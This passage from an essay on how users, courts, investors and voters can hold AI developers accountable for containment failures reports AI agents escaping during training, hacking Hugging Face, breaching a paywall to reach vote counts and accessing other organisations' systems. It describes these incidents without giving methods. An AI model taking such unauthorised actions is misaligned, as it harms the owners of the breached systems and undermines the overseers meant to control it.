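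The state also describes an escape on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. It alleges that the company detected the agent's behaviour within minutes, but that the training run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened. A customer who relies on OpenAI's monitoring would learn more from that delay than from an incident count.

Even an attorney general may not get the whole record. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has tested his claims. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major laboratory has identified. The spokesperson also said OpenAI has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address it (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the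 Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

The possible penalty depends heavily on what a court counts as a violation. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the total would be $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. But courts can also count misleading messages to customers as violations. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. Counting violations similarly for a false safety claim could make the penalty large enough to affect a developer's decisions.

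Other states are acting too. A coalition of 15 states is seeking answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Florida has sued, claiming that the company concealed serious risks of ChatGPT from the public (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). Eight more states sued on 14 October, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count five new private suits in the same week. The eight states allege that ChatGPT harmed its users, and such harm is easier to trace to a product on sale than an escape in a laboratory is.

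### Suing without a regulator

Nonprofit groups, not customers, filed the two main private suits over the break-ins. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) asked a California court to bar OpenAI from causing unauthorised access to other people's computers. LASST blames the break-ins on the company's decisions to disable safeguards and to give agents tasks they could not solve as intended (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). A recent California law helps plaintiffs by ruling out the defence that the AI acted on its own.

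LASST still has to show that the attack harmed it. California generally lets private parties sue under its Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. Hugging Face, the obvious victim, is not involved in the case (Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*). LASST argues that it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the attack. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association, although it did not count the cost of the lawsuit itself as a loss. OpenAI calls LASST's suit "completely without merit" (ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*).

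In November, four groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They claim the companies are knowingly building technology that poses catastrophic risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. Much of their evidence came from newspapers. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites press reports of an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and of an agent that got past a paywall to Georgia's vote counts. The groups could not have cited either incident if it had appeared only in a confidential report.

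A subscriber could also argue that she paid for an agent because of a false claim about its safety. In 2011, California's Supreme Court let people sue a lock maker on similar grounds, because they said they would not have bought its locks without the false "Made in U.S.A." labels. The subscriber would need to identify the claim and show that she had relied on it, so the argument would be little use against a developer that had kept quiet.

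A user's loss might be only a few months' subscription, far less than a lawyer would charge. Class actions solve this by combining many small claims, but companies' terms often ban them and send each customer to private arbitration. The US Supreme Court largely upheld such terms in 2011.

Paying subscribers have proposed a class action against AI developers over a different complaint. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which they argue would make their subscriptions less valuable. Other users might gladly accept slower progress in return for fewer containment failures, so a class of subscribers may not share one view of safety.

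Lawsuits can also help people who are not parties to them. In May 2026, EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, used evidence from Elon Musk's trial against Sam Altman to press Bonta to revisit his agreement with OpenAI over its restructuring. Users could use documents from the suits over the break-ins in the same way, if the courts do not seal them.

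### What investors hear, and what their votes can do

Anthropic filed its plan to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages cover risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes the risk that models might act against a user's intentions, for example by gaining access to other organisations' systems. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* describes another, that safeguards may be out of date or that someone may disable them by accident. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company cites its recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what can go wrong when AI acts autonomously.

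Users can learn much more about those incidents from Anthropic's own posts, which name the models and describe what they did step by step. Investors get a single document that sets out how such failures could damage the business, while users have to find the relevant posts and system cards themselves and work out what these mean for the version they run.

Investors also have better protection than users if the company leaves something out. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the filing contains a material falsehood or a misleading omission, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. In 2019, Facebook paid $100 million to settle the SEC's charge that it had told investors user data might be misused when it knew this had already happened. Anthropic's mention of its actual incidents should reduce the danger of presenting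 a known problem as hypothetical. People who subscribe to Claude after reading a system card have no equivalent right designed for them.

This protection does not guarantee a frank account. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi thinks the company is trying to sound like a normal business and plays down the danger considerably. But anyone can read the filing, so users can compare it with what the company tells its customers, and journalists can ask about any differences.

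Users who buy shares may also gain a vote. In 2021, an investment fund called Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, won three seats on the company's board after persuading large investors that ExxonMobil was handling climate risk badly. The campaign cost millions of dollars, so a few subscribers could not copy it without help.

Public shareholders would have even less chance of forcing Anthropic to publish fuller incident reports. As thezvi explains, one special share gives the founders collectively 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many shares the public buys. A separate trust chooses most of the directors. Public shareholders could embarrass the founders by voting for fuller reports, but could not outvote them.

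### Governments and voters as the forum

A parliamentary hearing can come close to Bovens's full definition of accountability, because members can question a company in public, judge its answers and propose a law. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal is the kind of case that warrants such a hearing. The government got an apology from OpenAI for giving notice late, and an individual patient would have struggled to get one.

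Australian parliamentary committees can summon witnesses and require documents, but they would struggle to enforce a summons against an executive in San Francisco. Australia's leverage comes mainly from its power to make laws for companies that sell there and from its government's spending on AI. Members of parliament would first ask about patients' data and the late notice. To act for users as well, they would need to ask which model was responsible and whether it or a closely related model was being sold.

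American voters could judge their government's handling of AI on 3 November 2026, less than four weeks after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false murder tip. Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

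That figure is weak evidence that voters were punishing containment failures. The pollsters combined AI with data centres, so a voter angry about her electricity bill would count alongside one who feared rogue agents. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, which suggests that local concerns mattered a great deal.

The result could still affect disclosure. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups plan to include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents in their oversight. Representative Lori Trahan is also rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting, and Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed that developers report promptly when they lose control of autonomous agents. But lawmakers have not agreed on the main parts of a bill or on whether it should override state laws, and President Trump has resisted measures that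 might slow the industry (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

Congress could also keep a promise to require incident reports without informing users, by having the reports sent only to officials. Users who wanted to see the reports would have to ask candidates whether the public could read them. Foreign users cannot vote in American elections, although American companies make many of the models they use.

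### Whether users are too scattered to act

Critics of a right to know can argue that users are poorly placed to hold a developer to account. Millions of people may each have a small interest in a developer's record, but few have enough at stake to study it, complain or sue. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people in a large group often leave the work to others because they will share the benefit either way. On this view, publishing the record gives users information but no power, and a regulator could make better use of the information.

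Supporters of a right to know can reply that a few people often act for the rest. Few of Fable 5's users can have read its system card closely, yet every customer whose request Anthropic downgraded was due to get a notice. A bank's lawyers, a consumer group or a reporter could likewise use an incident history to act for other users. They need that history to be public, since Public Citizen, without Bonta's power to issue subpoenas, had to rely largely on the press.

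However, these representatives have their own aims. A bank may keep what it learns to itself. Irreplaceable, one of the groups in the November suit, campaigns to halt all frontier AI development, which many satisfied customers would oppose. Journalists may cover a bizarre incident rather than an important one. Users depend less on any one representative when more people can read the record.

Governments can also give scattered consumers a formal way to demand an answer. In the United Kingdom, approved consumer groups can make a "super-complaint" about a market that they think is harming consumers, and the regulator must publish a response within 90 days. Citizens Advice made one in 2005 about payment protection insurance, which banks had sold to many people who did not need it or could not claim on it. The complaint led to official investigations, and banks paid more than £38 billion in compensation,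 but only after years of further action by regulators and courts. Citizens Advice could build its case from the experiences of people who had come to it for help. A group complaining about containment failures would have no such clients, so it would need the developers' records.
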